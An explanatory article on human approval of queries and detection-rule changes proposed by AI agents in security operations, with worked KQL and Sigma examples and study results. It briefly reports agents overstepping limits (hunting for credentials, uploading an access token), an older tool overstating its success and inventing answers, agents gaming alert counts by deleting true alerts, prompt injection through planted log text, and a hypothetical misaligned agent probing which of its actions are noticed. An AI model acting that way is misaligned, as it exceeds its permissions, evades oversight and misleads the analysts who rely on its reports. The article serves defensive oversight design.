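# Human approval of queries and detection-rule changes proposed by AI agents in security operations

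## What happens when an agent must ask before it runs a query?

Human approval is a safeguard for security teams that let AI agents search their logs and write the rules that raise alerts. The agent prepares a search or rule change, and the software holds it until a person approves or rejects it. The process varies considerably between products, and some well-known ones let the agent search without approval.

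### The team, the records and the agent

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that looks for and responds to intrusions into an organisation's computers and accounts. Its analysts investigate alerts and search telemetry, the records that computers, accounts and networks produce about activity such as sign-ins, program launches and sent mail. They write these searches as queries in a language such as KQL (Microsoft), SPL (Splunk), ES|QL (Elastic) or ordinary SQL.

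A detection rule is a stored query or program that runs continuously or on a schedule and raises an alert when it matches. Microsoft lets analysts turn the queries they hunt with into detection rules. But a rule keeps running unattended, so a change to a rule needs a different review than a hunting query does.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, studied the SOC of a large internet company, where filtering still left analysts hundreds of high-priority alerts to investigate each day (thousands, according to the paper's abstract). Each alert took an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 200 alerts a day would take 50 hours of work.

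An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over many steps to finish a task. In an investigation, its main tool is search. It runs a query, reads the results, and uses them to choose the next query. The system that Li and colleagues built works this way and takes less than four minutes per alert. Most of the attacks they examined left 3 to 10 linked events, so an agent tracing an attack backwards may well need several queries. If a person had to approve every query, 200 alerts a day at five queries each would produce 1,000 approval requests a day.

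### One odd sign-in, ninety days of mail

Take an invented firm with 2,000 staff. An alert reports that Dana Reyes, who works in finance, has signed in from a country where she has never worked. The analyst on duty asks an agent to find out whether somebody else is using her account. Intruders who take over a finance mailbox often send false payment instructions from it, so the agent sensibly wants to see what mail went out soon after the sign-in. It proposes this KQL query:

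```kusto
EntraIdSignInEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(90d)
| where ErrorCode == 0
| project SignInTime = Timestamp, AccountObjectId, AccountUpn, IPAddress, Country
| join kind=inner (
    EmailEvents
    | where Timestamp > ago(90d)
    | project MailTime = Timestamp, SenderObjectId, RecipientEmailAddress, Subject
  ) on $left.AccountObjectId == $right.SenderObjectId
| where MailTime between (SignInTime .. (SignInTime + 1h))
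```

KQL runs from top to bottom, and each vertical bar hands the rows so far to the next step.

- `EntraIdSignInEvents` names the table to start from, Microsoft's record of sign-ins to its Entra identity service.
- `where Timestamp > ago(90d)` keeps the last 90 days.
- `where ErrorCode == 0` keeps the sign-ins that succeeded.
- `project SignInTime = …` keeps five columns and drops the rest: the time, the account's internal identifier, its sign-in name, the network address and the country.
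- `join kind=inner (` starts to match those sign-ins with rows from a second table. Rows without a partner drop out.
- `EmailEvents` is that second table, a record of mail sent and received.
- The second `where Timestamp > ago(90d)` takes 90 days of mail too.
- The second `project` keeps the time, the sender's identifier, the recipient and the subject line.
- `) on $left.AccountObjectId == $right.SenderObjectId` sets the condition for a match: the account that signed in is also the account that sent the mail.
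- The last `where` keeps only mail that left within an hour of the sign-in.

The query is valid and would answer the question about Dana. It would also answer the same question about everybody else in the firm for three months, because no line names her. One user and seven days would do. The analyst could change both `90d` to `7d` and add one line after the first time filter:

```kusto
| where AccountUpn == "dana.reyes@example.com"
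```

Counted in days of one person's activity, the original asks for 180,000 (2,000 people times 90 days) and the trimmed version for 7.

Microsoft's own storage has only recently made such a wide window possible. Microsoft says its hunting tool explores up to 30 days of raw data, and at its Ignite conference in November 2026 it announced 90 days of built-in retention, which is still in preview. Over-broad queries, however, are not unusual. In one case in the SOC that Li and colleagues studied, an earlier tool built on a language model pulled every log field, lost track of the one that mattered and failed to find the source of the attack.

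### The approval gate, step by step

The approval gate is the point where the software stops the agent until a person approves, edits or rejects the proposal. The full sequence in Dana's case is as follows.

1. **The agent drafts a proposal.** It fills in a call to the search tool, with the query as the argument. The proposal consists of that query and whatever else the software shows the analyst, for example a reason for the search.
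2. **The software pauses.** It intercepts the call before anything reaches the telemetry.
3. **The analyst decides.** Haystack, a framework from deepset for building agents, shows the tool's name, description and parameters and offers three answers: run the call as it stands, change the parameters first, or reject it. Here the sensible answer is to change them.
4. **The software runs exactly what the analyst approved.** If the analyst cut the query down to Dana and seven days, the shorter text runs. An agent that could still alter the query after this point would make the approval worthless.
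5. **The result returns to the agent.** The model reads the rows and picks its next step, which may be another proposal.
6. **The software records the decision.** The record should show who decided, when, on what evidence, and what then ran.

The software has to enforce the pause, because the model may fail to follow an instruction such as "ask before you search". Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide to building approval gates, lets the agent summarise evidence and recommend an action, while a fixed workflow controls the pause, the decision and what runs afterwards. The guide's worked example is about keeping an online shop's checkout running, so it applies to security by analogy, but the mechanism is the same.

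Approval is also separate from permission. In *Approve a Tool in Chat (Human-in-the-Loop)*, Spring AI Community's tutorial for another agent framework, the sandbox and risk settings determine what a tool may do at all, and human approval determines whether a particular call runs. An analyst with no right to read mail records should not be able to obtain them by approving an agent's query.

### Rejection and silence

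When the analyst rejects the query, the search does not run. In Haystack, the rejection goes back to the model as feedback and the agent continues. An analyst can therefore expect a better second proposal after replying "only Dana, last seven days" than after just clicking "no", which gives the model no reason for the rejection. Elastic's workflow instead follows a fixed sequence. After a rejection, it records the decision with the reviewer's notes and runs no action.

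When nobody answers, the software can wait or treat the silence as a refusal. Elastic's workflow step waits indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. The worked example caps the whole run at 30 minutes so that nobody approves an action on stale evidence. In Elastic's chat product, a helper agent started by another agent has no person to ask, so the software declines the call. The guide rules out approval by default: "don't convert silence into approval."

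Waiting for approval prevents unapproved actions, but an intruder may keep working while the query sits in a queue. Any authorised reviewer can resume a paused Elastic workflow, which helps across shifts. Elastic warns, however, that a team with more than a few paused runs needs a proper list of pending decisions, or those decisions become a backlog that nobody sees.

### Approval before, supervision afterwards

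An analyst can also oversee an agent without approving anything in advance. The analyst can read through the agent's queries and results when it has finished or, as a middle option, watch it work and interrupt it. Elastic's chat, for instance, lists each tool call as it happens, lets the analyst open the call to see its parameters, and has a stop button.

An analyst who reviews the agent's work afterwards can still catch a wrong conclusion. The analyst notices that the query was too broad, runs a narrower one, and discounts what the agent reported. But the analyst can't undo the first search, which in the example has already sent the subject lines of 2,000 people's mail to the model.

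Elastic generally advises against requiring approval for searches. Its guide places the pause immediately before the first step that increases impact and lets the workflow gather evidence freely, because searching usually does not touch the affected service. That seems right for a search of one user's sign-ins over a week, where approval would mostly add delay. It is less convincing for the ninety-day query, because a search that changes nothing can still expose data, run up costs or mislead the investigation.

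### How Elastic, Google and Microsoft handle agent queries

What follows comes from the vendors' documentation, which describes how the products should behave. It is no evidence of how analysts use them.

**Elastic Agent Builder** lets customers add their own tools to an agent and choose, tool by tool, whether the agent must ask. As of November 2026 Elastic offers three settings. "Never" is the default, and the tool runs without a prompt. With "Once" the agent asks the first time it calls the tool in a conversation, and the answer covers every later call to that tool in the same conversation. "Always" means a prompt every time. (On version 9.5 of the software the feature needs release 9.5.5 or later.)

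ES|QL tools run a prewritten query with blanks for the agent to fill in, while index search tools let the model write the query itself. The confirmation setting covers both kinds of query tool, but administrators can set it only through the API. It doesn't appear when they open the tool on screen, so a team will require approval for queries only if someone knows to look for the setting.

Even then, approval is a weak check. The prompt for a custom tool shows the tool's ID and two buttons, Allow and Deny, but Elastic states that it leaves out the parameters. If Dana's analyst were using such a tool, the prompt would not show that the search covers ninety days and everyone, and it would offer no way to edit the query. "Once" weakens the check further, because an analyst who approves a seven-day search in the morning will not be asked to approve a ninety-day search through the same tool later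 in that conversation. A refusal also carries over, so denying the broad query blocks the narrow one too.

Even when a customer sets a query tool to "Always", an agent may still reach the same records without asking. Every agent in the product has built-in tools for calling Elastic's own interfaces, and these tools run read operations, including searches, without a prompt. Calls from outside the product's own agents, for example through Elastic's Tools API, also skip the confirmation. Access control still applies in all these cases, because tools run with the privileges of the user or of the key that a program signs in with. Elastic therefore tells customers to grant only the privileges each user needs and not to treat prompts as a substitute.

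**Google's Threat Hunt Agent** does not need approval for individual queries. According to the August 2026 version of Google's *Threat Hunt agent overview*, the analyst picks a threat to look for (such as a known attacker group or a type of malware), a time window and, where applicable, an environment, then clicks Begin Hunt. The agent plans and runs its searches in the background, typically for 60 to 90 minutes, then posts one of three verdicts: substantial evidence, evidence found, or threat not found. The analyst can then open each step and read the exact queries, the number of relevant events and the evidence.

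The person approves the hunt and inspects the queries later. Fixed limits also provide some of the control that an approver might. The time window is seven days unless the analyst changes it, and it cannot exceed 30 days. During the preview, a customer can run up to two hunts at once and five a day, though Google attributes this quota to managing computing capacity rather than to safety.

**Microsoft's Threat Hunting Agent**, in preview since December 2025, answers questions that analysts type in plain English. It appears to run its KQL queries without prior approval. An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's page on the agent, hosted on an unofficial mirror site, describes the query as "generated and run automatically". Microsoft's own site lists answers, KQL queries and results among the agent's outputs and describes the agent as the default mode, which is consistent with automatic execution, but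 Microsoft does not explicitly state there that queries run without approval. The analyst sees the query afterwards in the editor, with an explanation of how it was generated. The Security Analyst Agent, a sister product, also retrieves data itself and supplies the KQL and its plan with the finished report.

*Security Copilot for SOC* (cristinadagamah, 2025), which introduced the hunting agent on Microsoft's blog, promoted it mainly on the grounds that analysts don't need to know KQL. But an analyst who cannot read a query can hardly judge whether to approve it.

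The same side panel has an older mode, the Query assistant, which comes much closer to requiring approval. It writes one KQL query from a plain-English request, and the analyst reviews the query, then runs it or moves it to the editor to change it first. The analyst can review the query before it runs only if the setting "Run generated query automatically", which the user controls, is off. For both modes, Microsoft recommends that analysts check the accuracy of complex queries, meaning those that combine joins with filtering and aggregation. The query about Dana has a join and several filters, which the analyst can check in the Query assistant before the search runs.

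## What can go wrong when an agent runs a query, and what does approval prevent?

Agent designers often treat reading as safe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model approves actions in the user's place. File reads and text searches skip even that check, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The same post nevertheless counts one search as dangerous. A coding agent hit a sign-in error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The search changed nothing on the machine, but the agent could have picked up credentials issued for a different job. A company's telemetry contains far more for an agent to find, including typed commands that contain passwords.

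*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that defensive agents often need human approval, while agents that look for weaknesses to exploit act more freely. The survey describes how people design these agents, but what approval prevents depends on the type of harm.

### The bill and the load on the search system

Some log stores charge for each gigabyte that a search reads. In 2025, Microsoft listed a price of $0.005 per gigabyte when it introduced its Sentinel data lake, a cheaper store for older logs. Amazon has long charged the same rate, $5 per terabyte, for its Athena search service.

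To price the search for Dana Reyes, assume that each of the firm's 2,000 people produces 20 sign-in records and 100 mail records a day, 20 of them for sent mail, and that each record takes up 5 kilobytes. The two tables then grow by 1.2 gigabytes a day.

| | Broad query | Trimmed query |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 90 days | 7 days |
| Data read | 108 GB | 8.4 GB |
| Cost of one query | $0.54 | $0.04 |
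| Cost of 1,000 queries | $540 | $42 |
| Pairs of sign-in and sent mail to compare | 6.48 billion | 19,600 |

A single 54-cent query is a minor expense, but 1,000 a day would cost about $197,000 a year, compared with $15,000 for the trimmed version. Tables that record every program launch are much larger. If such a table grows by 100 gigabytes a day, one ninety-day search costs $45 and a seven-day search costs $3.50.

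Only the shorter window lowers the bill. When a store sorts its records by time, the engine usually has to read everybody's records for the week to find Dana's, so the line that names her saves nothing.

That line reduces the load. The one-hour filter comes after the join, so unless the engine optimizes the query, the broad version builds billions of pairs before filtering them. Microsoft's hunting tool, which the example uses, limits processor time instead of charging per gigabyte, so the broad query may time out or use up capacity that other analysts need.

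An analyst can see from the query that its time window is long, it specifies no user, and it applies the time filter late. But a scan cap or time limit stops a query that uses too many resources without anyone reading it, so resource use is the weakest reason to require human approval. These limits don't stop a stream of small queries that each stay under the cap.

### Employees' private data

The analyst can judge much of this harm in advance, because the broad query doesn't specify a user and includes `Subject` among its columns. Restricted credentials could block the agent from the mail table, and masking could hide the subject lines.

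Neither measure works well if the investigation needs the subject lines. Some of Dana's emails may be about an illness or a pay dispute, and the analyst finds that out only when the query returns the rows.

An agent can also receive private data without proposing a query for anyone to approve. In a post about its own security team, Elastic describes a fixed workflow that checks Workday, the company's personnel system, to see whether the user behind an alert joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90. An agent then labels the user a new hire, leaving soon, or neither. Departures matter to investigators because people sometimes take files with them, but a resignation may still be secret from most colleagues. The agent never proposes this lookup, because the company decided on it once, when it built the workflow.

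### Results that leave in a later tool call

Once a query has run, the rows it returns are in the agent's context (the text the model works from), and the agent can send them elsewhere in any later tool call. Anthropic's incident log for its coding agents has two such cases. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Another, to get help with a script, composed a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing text.

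A security agent could do the same with log data. For example, it might find a suspicious link in Dana's email and submit the full URL to an outside reputation service. If the URL contains a password-reset code, the service receives that code too.

Query results can also leak through routine reporting. Elastic's triage agents finish with a summary that a workflow posts to the case file and the team's Slack channel. Anyone who can read the channel can then see what the agent found, including people who may not be allowed to search the mail logs themselves, though Elastic reports no leak.

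The analyst who approves the search cannot foresee this harm, because the agent has not yet written the later call that sends the data. An analyst would have to approve that call too. A team can also withhold tools that send data outside. In Elastic's design, only one of the three agents can run searches, and the agent that writes the summary has no tools, though the summary can still contain more than its readers should see.

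### The false all-clear

A false all-clear is the conclusion that no intrusion happened, based on a query that could not have found one. It is probably the most serious of these harms, because the team stops looking while the intruder is still inside.

Both versions of the Dana query can produce a false all-clear because they keep only mail sent within an hour of a sign-in. If an intruder signs in, reads the mailbox for an afternoon and sends a forged invoice the next morning in the same session, the search misses the invoice, and the agent may report that no such mail went out. Trimming the search period to seven days adds another gap if the intruder first got in on day eight, so an analyst who narrows the query to protect other people's privacy can make a false all-clear more likely.

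Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, point to a different mechanism, in which a query filters on the wrong column and returns no rows and no error. Their paper contains an example, apparently by accident. The introduction gives the request "which devices connected to 89.12.55.1 in the last week" and refers to a KQL query that keeps rows where `LocalIP` has that value. But `LocalIP` is the device's own address, and the remote address is in `RemoteIP`. The caption under the query correctly describes it as a search for connections *from* that address. An analyst asking about an outside server would probably get an empty table. Changing the column to `RemoteIP` would not be enough, because the query keeps only each device's latest connection before it filters, so it would miss a device that had since connected to anything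 else.

An analyst who knows the tables could catch both mistakes by reading the query. Other causes are harder to see:

- A limit can drop the evidence. In one test in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a prewritten search returned only the top ten values per field and silently left out the attacker's eleventh server address.
- The agent can search in the wrong place. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, describe an agent that queried a web-access log that was not available. It never retrieved the records from the affected computer that showed which program had created a suspicious file, although those records were there.
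- The rows can come back without reaching the model. In another test in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, allowing three times as much text into the prompt raised the share of attack indicators found from 27% to 98%.

Restricted credentials, row caps and masked fields do not prevent a false all-clear, and each can cause one by hiding the row that mattered.

### A search that the intruder notices

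A query on stored telemetry runs in a central database, where an intruder on Dana's laptop would not normally see it. Some tools instead query the computer itself. The open-source program osquery, for instance, presents a running machine as a set of SQL tables, so that this line lists the programs running at that moment:

```sql
SELECT name, path FROM processes;
```

An intruder with administrator rights may notice the search tool running and delete files or move to another machine. The analyst can't tell from the SQL where it will run, so they have to know which tool will receive it. Credentials that reach only stored logs remove the risk, but the team then loses data that exists only on the live machine, such as the contents of its memory. The studies below all used logs that had already been collected, so they provide no evidence on how often this harm occurs.

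### What a reviewer can stop

The reviewer decides before the query runs, so they can judge what data it is written to retrieve but not what it will return. The table shows what this means for each harm.

| Harm | Can a reviewer see it in the query text? | Would a technical limit stop it without a reviewer? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bill or overloaded search system | Mostly. The window and joins are visible, the volume of data is not. | Yes, a scan cap or time limit. | Many cheap queries under the cap |
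| Exposure of employees' data | Partly. The people and columns are visible, the contents are not. | Partly, with restricted credentials and masked fields. | Sensitive text in fields that the investigation needs |
| Results leaving in a later tool call | No. The later call does not exist yet. | Partly, if the agent has no tool that sends data out. | Summaries that reach too many readers |
| False all-clear | Sometimes. A wrong column or short window is visible, a missing log is not. | No, and a row cap can cause one. | Missing logs, cut-off results and misread rows |
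| Alerting an intruder | Only if the analyst also knows which tool will run it. | Yes, credentials for stored logs only. | Cases that need data from the live machine |

So approval of queries does the most good against over-broad access to people's data and against visible mistakes in the logic.

### Why would an agent propose a harmful query?

Anthropic's post gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It wrote them for coding agents, but each has an equivalent in log search:

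- Overeagerness. The agent wants to help and goes further than the user would allow. Asked about Dana's account, it searches recorded command lines for the word "password", hoping to sign in to the mail system and look for itself.
- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far its action reaches. It filters on names that start with "dana" and retrieves the mail of three other people, or it leaves out the user altogether, as in the running example.
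- Prompt injection. Text that an outsider has planted in the logs can lead the agent to treat it as an instruction and run a search that the outsider wants, such as one for password-reset mail.
- A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own. It might search for alerts about its own service account, to learn which of its actions people notice. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this cause in practice.

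The reviewer usually cannot tell the four causes apart, but this makes little difference to the decision because Anthropic's answer to all of them is to block the action. Overeagerness may be the hardest to catch because, as Anthropic observes, it looks like reasonable problem-solving. For example, a reviewer could mistake a search for passwords during an account investigation for thoroughness.

### How often do agents reach the wrong verdict?

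The measurements below come from security investigations, not coding, and mostly concern unintentional mistakes. The published tests did not have a person approve each query, so the error rates indicate how often an approver would face mistakes, but not how many they would catch.

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four fairly small models a bare alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and half an hour of logs from a web server. One set of logs recorded an attacker probing the server and guessing passwords, while the other contained no malicious activity. The model chose up to four prewritten queries, could add one SQL query of its own, and searched the text logs for keywords. Separate calls to the same model then summarised the results and gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, with one more round of searching if there was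 too little evidence. The software accepted only read-only SQL queries with a time window and a row limit. Each model investigated each set of logs 100 times.

| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Attack left uncertain | Harmless logs left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
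| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 2% | 14% |

Overall, the models called the attack benign in 7 of 400 runs when they could search the logs. With only the alert and an overview of the logs, the same models called it benign in 136 of 400 runs and never called it malicious. GPT-5-mini had a perfect score on the attack, but it was also uncertain about every harmless run, so an analyst would have to check all of those.

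A false all-clear rate below 2% is encouraging, though it comes from many repetitions of one noisy attack, with 286 failed sign-ins for a single user. The models were fairly consistent on this case, but that is little evidence of how they would handle an intruder who signs in to Dana's account with the correct password.

On real alerts, the share of correct verdicts from Elastic's triage agents rose from about 60% to 92% after the team gave them more context, without changing the model. The added context included written instructions for each detection rule, the personnel data, and how analysts had closed similar cases in the last 30 days. At 200 alerts a day, an 8% error rate would mean 16 wrong verdicts a day.

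"Correct" here means that the agent's verdict matched the reason the analyst gave when closing the case. The analyst can see the verdict first, and Elastic has added a button that accepts it, fills in the closing notes and closes the case in one click. Accepting a verdict without checking it therefore raises the measured accuracy. Elastic also tells its agents to treat analysts' past closures as the truth, so a false all-clear that an analyst accepts becomes evidence for later verdicts, and the error can spread. Elastic does not report the number of cases or how many of the errors were attacks that the agent called harmless.

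### How often are the queries themselves wrong?

Muzammil and colleagues tested how well language models turn plain-English requests into KQL, using 230 request-query pairs from Microsoft. In their best system, a small model drafted the query and a larger one corrected it. Of its queries, 98.7% were valid KQL and 90.6% also matched the database's tables and columns. A comparable system built on GPT-5 had a match rate of 86.1%. On 83 queries that other people had written independently, the best system's match rate fell to 83.1%.

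These figures leave out the errors that matter most for a false all-clear. A query that names a nonexistent column will normally fail with an error message, and the agent can try again. The `LocalIP` query fits the tables, so it triggers no such error. Many queries could therefore score well for fit and still answer the wrong question. *SynRAG* (2025) reports a visible failure, in which an unaided DeepSeek model wrote a query for IBM's QRadar with wrong field names and an invalid structure. The paper's main scores measure how closely the wording of a generated query resembles an expert's, which is also a poor guide to whether the two would find the same events.

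### How much evidence do agents miss?

A full investigation takes many queries, and a mistake in one affects the next. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Microsoft) tested agents on 589 questions about eight staged attacks, which they answered by writing SQL to search 57 tables of security logs. An agent earned 1 point for the right answer and a fraction of a point for finding steps on the way to it, so an average score is not the percentage of answers that were right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, and GPT-4o averaged 0.293. Every question had an answer in the logs, so the test could not show whether an agent recognises that nothing happened.

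The newer *LEGION* benchmark (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the vendor Legion Security, adds harmless events that look like attacks. It places 74 attack scenarios in the logs of two simulated companies and tests five agent designs. One decoy closely resembles Dana's alert. In it, a travelling employee signs in from an unfamiliar country on an unknown device. The agents found 82% to 88% of the attackers' addresses and domains, but only 61% to 72% of the addresses and domains they reported belonged to the attack.

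An analyst who acted on such a report would spend time on innocent addresses and miss some of the attacker's. When one simulated company had three times as many logged events, the share of one agent design's reports that were correct fell from 69% to 65%.

Wang and colleagues applied a stricter test: whether an agent's queries returned enough records to prove each step of an attack. They counted only steps that the logs could prove. Across eleven models and seven versions of the logs, some with whole sources removed, the queries returned enough evidence for 44.3% of these steps, and the final reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0%.

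Results varied widely between models. With all the logs available, GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the steps and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%, while a fixed set of opening queries retrieved enough for 16.4%. Models are improving, so figures from 2025 probably understate what current agents can do. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's searches missed about one provable step in five.

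Approving queries would not prevent all of the losses. When Wang and colleagues removed the network logs, the agent's reports no longer supported some steps they had previously supported, although proof was still available. In 27.3% of those cases, the agent's queries had returned the proof but its report left it out, so an analyst who approved every query would have had no reason to object.

Li and colleagues still provide the best evidence from a working SOC. When they checked the company's older tool by hand in January 2026, it had found the true origin of the attack in 64.7% of cases, well below the success rate the tool reported. They also tested it on 25 alerts that nobody could have resolved from the surviving logs. It reported success on 22, 18 and 17 of them in three trials, though they had picked these alerts because the tool had previously invented answers for them. Their replacement,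 which restricts the model to query templates and gives it instructions for widening a search that finds nothing, made the same mistake on 3, 2 and 2.

The templates had a large effect even with the same underlying model. On 175 resolvable alerts, the older tool succeeded in 61.1% and the new one in 92.2%. In production, staff checked 980 of the new system's investigations and confirmed more than 96%. Of the failures traced to a cause, 61.8% happened because the relevant logs had passed their retention date, which an analyst could not have fixed by editing the query.

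## Why does a change to a detection rule need a different review?

A rule change stays in force until somebody undoes it, whereas a query ends when it returns its rows, and an analyst who distrusts the answer can run another one. In the worst case, an agent changes a rule so that it no longer matches an attack. The team then sees no alert, just as it would if there were no attack.

Most detection rules never raise an alert, so a rule that stops firing because an agent broke it looks just like most others. *Ruling the Rules*, a study of how security teams manage detection rules, examined rulesets that raised more than 62 million alerts, yet the vast majority of their rules never fired.

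### A folder exclusion that hides an attack

The numbers in this example are invented, as is the deployment tool, Rollout. Dana Reyes's firm has a rule that raises an alert when PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, starts with an encoded command. Intruders encode commands to disguise them, but the firm also uses Rollout, which encodes commands when it installs software. The rule raises 400 alerts a week, and an analyst asks the agent to reduce the false alarms.

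The rule is in Sigma, an open format that software translates into KQL, SPL and other query languages:

```yaml
title: PowerShell started with an encoded command
logsource:
  category: process_creation
  product: windows
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: ' -EncodedCommand '
  condition: selection
```

An event must satisfy both lines under `selection` to raise an alert. The agent proposes to exclude PowerShell whenever the program that started it is in Rollout's folder:

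```yaml
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: ' -EncodedCommand '
  filter_rollout:
    ParentImage|startswith: 'C:\ProgramData\Rollout\'
  condition: selection and not filter_rollout
```

Alerts fall to 20 a week. But the firm also keeps recordings of three test attacks, in which encoded PowerShell starts from a Word document, from a scheduled task, and from a program that an ordinary user has copied into the Rollout folder. The original rule detects all three. The new one misses the copied program because it excludes everything in that folder, and any user at this firm can write to the folder.

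Of the 380 alerts that disappeared, 372 came from a single program, `rollout.exe`, running under Windows' own SYSTEM account. The other eight came from a helper program. A narrower exclusion names the main program and the account:

```yaml
  filter_rollout:
    ParentImage: 'C:\ProgramData\Rollout\rollout.exe'
    User: 'NT AUTHORITY\SYSTEM'
  condition: selection and not filter_rollout
```

The exclusion applies only if both lines are true. The copied program has a different name and runs under an ordinary account, so the rule detects it again.

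| Rule | Alerts a week | Work at 15 minutes each | Word document | Scheduled task | Copied program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 100 hours | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Whole folder excluded | 20 | 5 hours | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| One program and account excluded | 28 | 7 hours | Detected | Detected | Detected |

The narrower version takes two more hours of work a week than the folder exclusion. An intruder who takes control of Rollout could still send encoded commands to every computer without triggering this rule. The firm may well accept that risk, but a person who understands it should make that decision.

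### Fewer alerts don't prove that a rule is better

If an agent told to reduce false alarms is judged only by the number of alerts, it can succeed by removing true alerts. Deleting the rule would get the best possible score, because the rule would then produce no alerts.

Real attacks are too rare to have much effect on the share of alerts that a change handles correctly. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to attacks. A change that silenced every alert there would have been correct for 99.99% of them.

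The noisy rules may also be the ones a team needs most. In *Ruling the Rules*, 0.5% of the rules accounted for more than 80% of the alerts and of the incidents that analysts investigated. An agent that starts with the noisiest rules is therefore editing the ones that produce most of the team's cases.

Human teams have a similar bias. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations who write or manage rules for detecting attacks in network traffic. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raises and 16 by its false positives, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One organisation tries out new rules on traffic from its biggest customers and treats a lack of alerts as a sign that a rule is well written, so a rule that could never match anything would pass.

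Vermeer and colleagues also found hardly any process for using missed attacks to improve the rules. Their interviews ended in March 2022 and covered human rule writers, not agents. Still, an agent that learns from such a team's past decisions will probably pick up the same preference for rules that raise few alerts.

### Exclusions tend to stay

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced 8,234 revisions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of Sigma rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. By the study's estimate, 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. (The program that identified them was right about 83% of the time when checked against hand labels, so the counts are approximate.)

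Exclusions plausibly stay in place because nobody is responsible for removing them. Someone adds an exclusion because noise is a problem that day, but removing it requires finding out why it was added, whether the reason still holds and whether anything now depends on it.

Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only one for an attack technique, which was the case for 84 of the 329 techniques. A program without special rights could meet 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file path just by choosing its filename. Such gaps can be used in practice. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely deployed rules on a live company network.

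These findings come from a public collection of rules, not a company's own, and they do not separate changes proposed by agents from other changes. But an agent that proposes an exclusion after every false alarm could add exclusions much faster than people do.

### What each step of the review catches

The reviewer can start with a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new rule. In the example, the diff shows that the exclusion covers a whole folder, and a reviewer who knows that any user can write there will object. The diff doesn't show how many events the new line affects, and a dangerous edit can look trivial. In 2021, a SigmaHQ maintainer edited a rule that detects password theft from LSASS, the Windows process that holds sign-in secrets. The edit only added one program, `taskhostw.exe`, to an existing list of exclusions.

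A text comparison shows that line, but a tool that compares only the rule's structure reports no change. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, structural comparison misses 31% of the narrowing in SigmaHQ for this reason. Sigma also allows separate filter files that apply an exclusion to many rules at once. The reviewer has to compare those files too, because the text of the individual rules stays the same.

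Unit tests run the rule on a few prepared records and check whether it raises an alert for each. They catch misspelled fields and broken conditions. But if the agent writes both the rule and the tests, the same mistake can appear in both. For example, the folder exclusion would pass a test written on the assumption that everything in Rollout's folder is harmless.

Tests on synthetic logs can also overstate how well a rule works. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), a set of automatically generated rules fired on 30 of 50 attacks in a test harness with synthetic logs, but on only 15 in a real log-search system. The attacks were prompts aimed at language models, so the drop may differ in size for rules for company computers, but the same problem could arise there.

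A backtest, which runs the changed rule on past telemetry, is good at catching floods of alerts. Staff at one organisation told Vermeer and colleagues about a vendor's rule that treated any use of an outdated Windows file-sharing protocol as malicious. Many companies still used the protocol legitimately, so the rule "broke everything" when it went live. A backtest on customers' traffic would probably have exposed the problem.

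For an exclusion, the reviewer needs to see which alerts disappear as well as how many. Grouping them by program would show the analyst in the example that `rollout.exe` caused 372 of the 380 alerts. But past telemetry contains only attacks that have already happened, so if no intruder has ever used the Rollout folder, a backtest won't reveal the risk of excluding it.

Replaying known attacks fills part of that gap. A team can stage attacks with a library such as Atomic Red Team, which contains small tests of individual techniques, record the telemetry, and run both versions of the rule on it. In the example, the replay exposes the missed attack only because one of the three recordings happens to use the right folder, and the agent's proposal would pass with the other two alone. Every new exclusion should therefore come with at least one test attack designed to exploit it. Even then, replay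 can't show whether the rule detects techniques that nobody has recorded.

The new version can then run on live telemetry for a trial period without sending alerts to analysts, while the old version keeps sending them. The trial catches unexpected noise and excessive load, including problems caused by changes since the backtest period. It is weak evidence about missed attacks, because an attack that happens once a year has about a 4% chance of falling within a two-week trial.

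An expiry date prompts somebody to reconsider the exclusion. If the exclusion for Rollout expires after 90 days and the firm still needs it, the alerts return and analysts notice. Without an expiry date, an exclusion that the firm no longer needs can go unnoticed. The date doesn't protect against attacks during those 90 days, and a reviewer can renew the exclusion without examining it.

Finally, the team needs a saved copy of the old rule and someone with the rights to restore it. An earlier study of rule histories, which Dhananjeyan and Kumaran extend, found that reverted changes took a median of 114.5 hours to undo, a figure that excludes changes nobody reverted. Restoring the rule does not recover alerts missed in the meantime, so the team also has to run the old rule over the telemetry from that period, if it still has the data.

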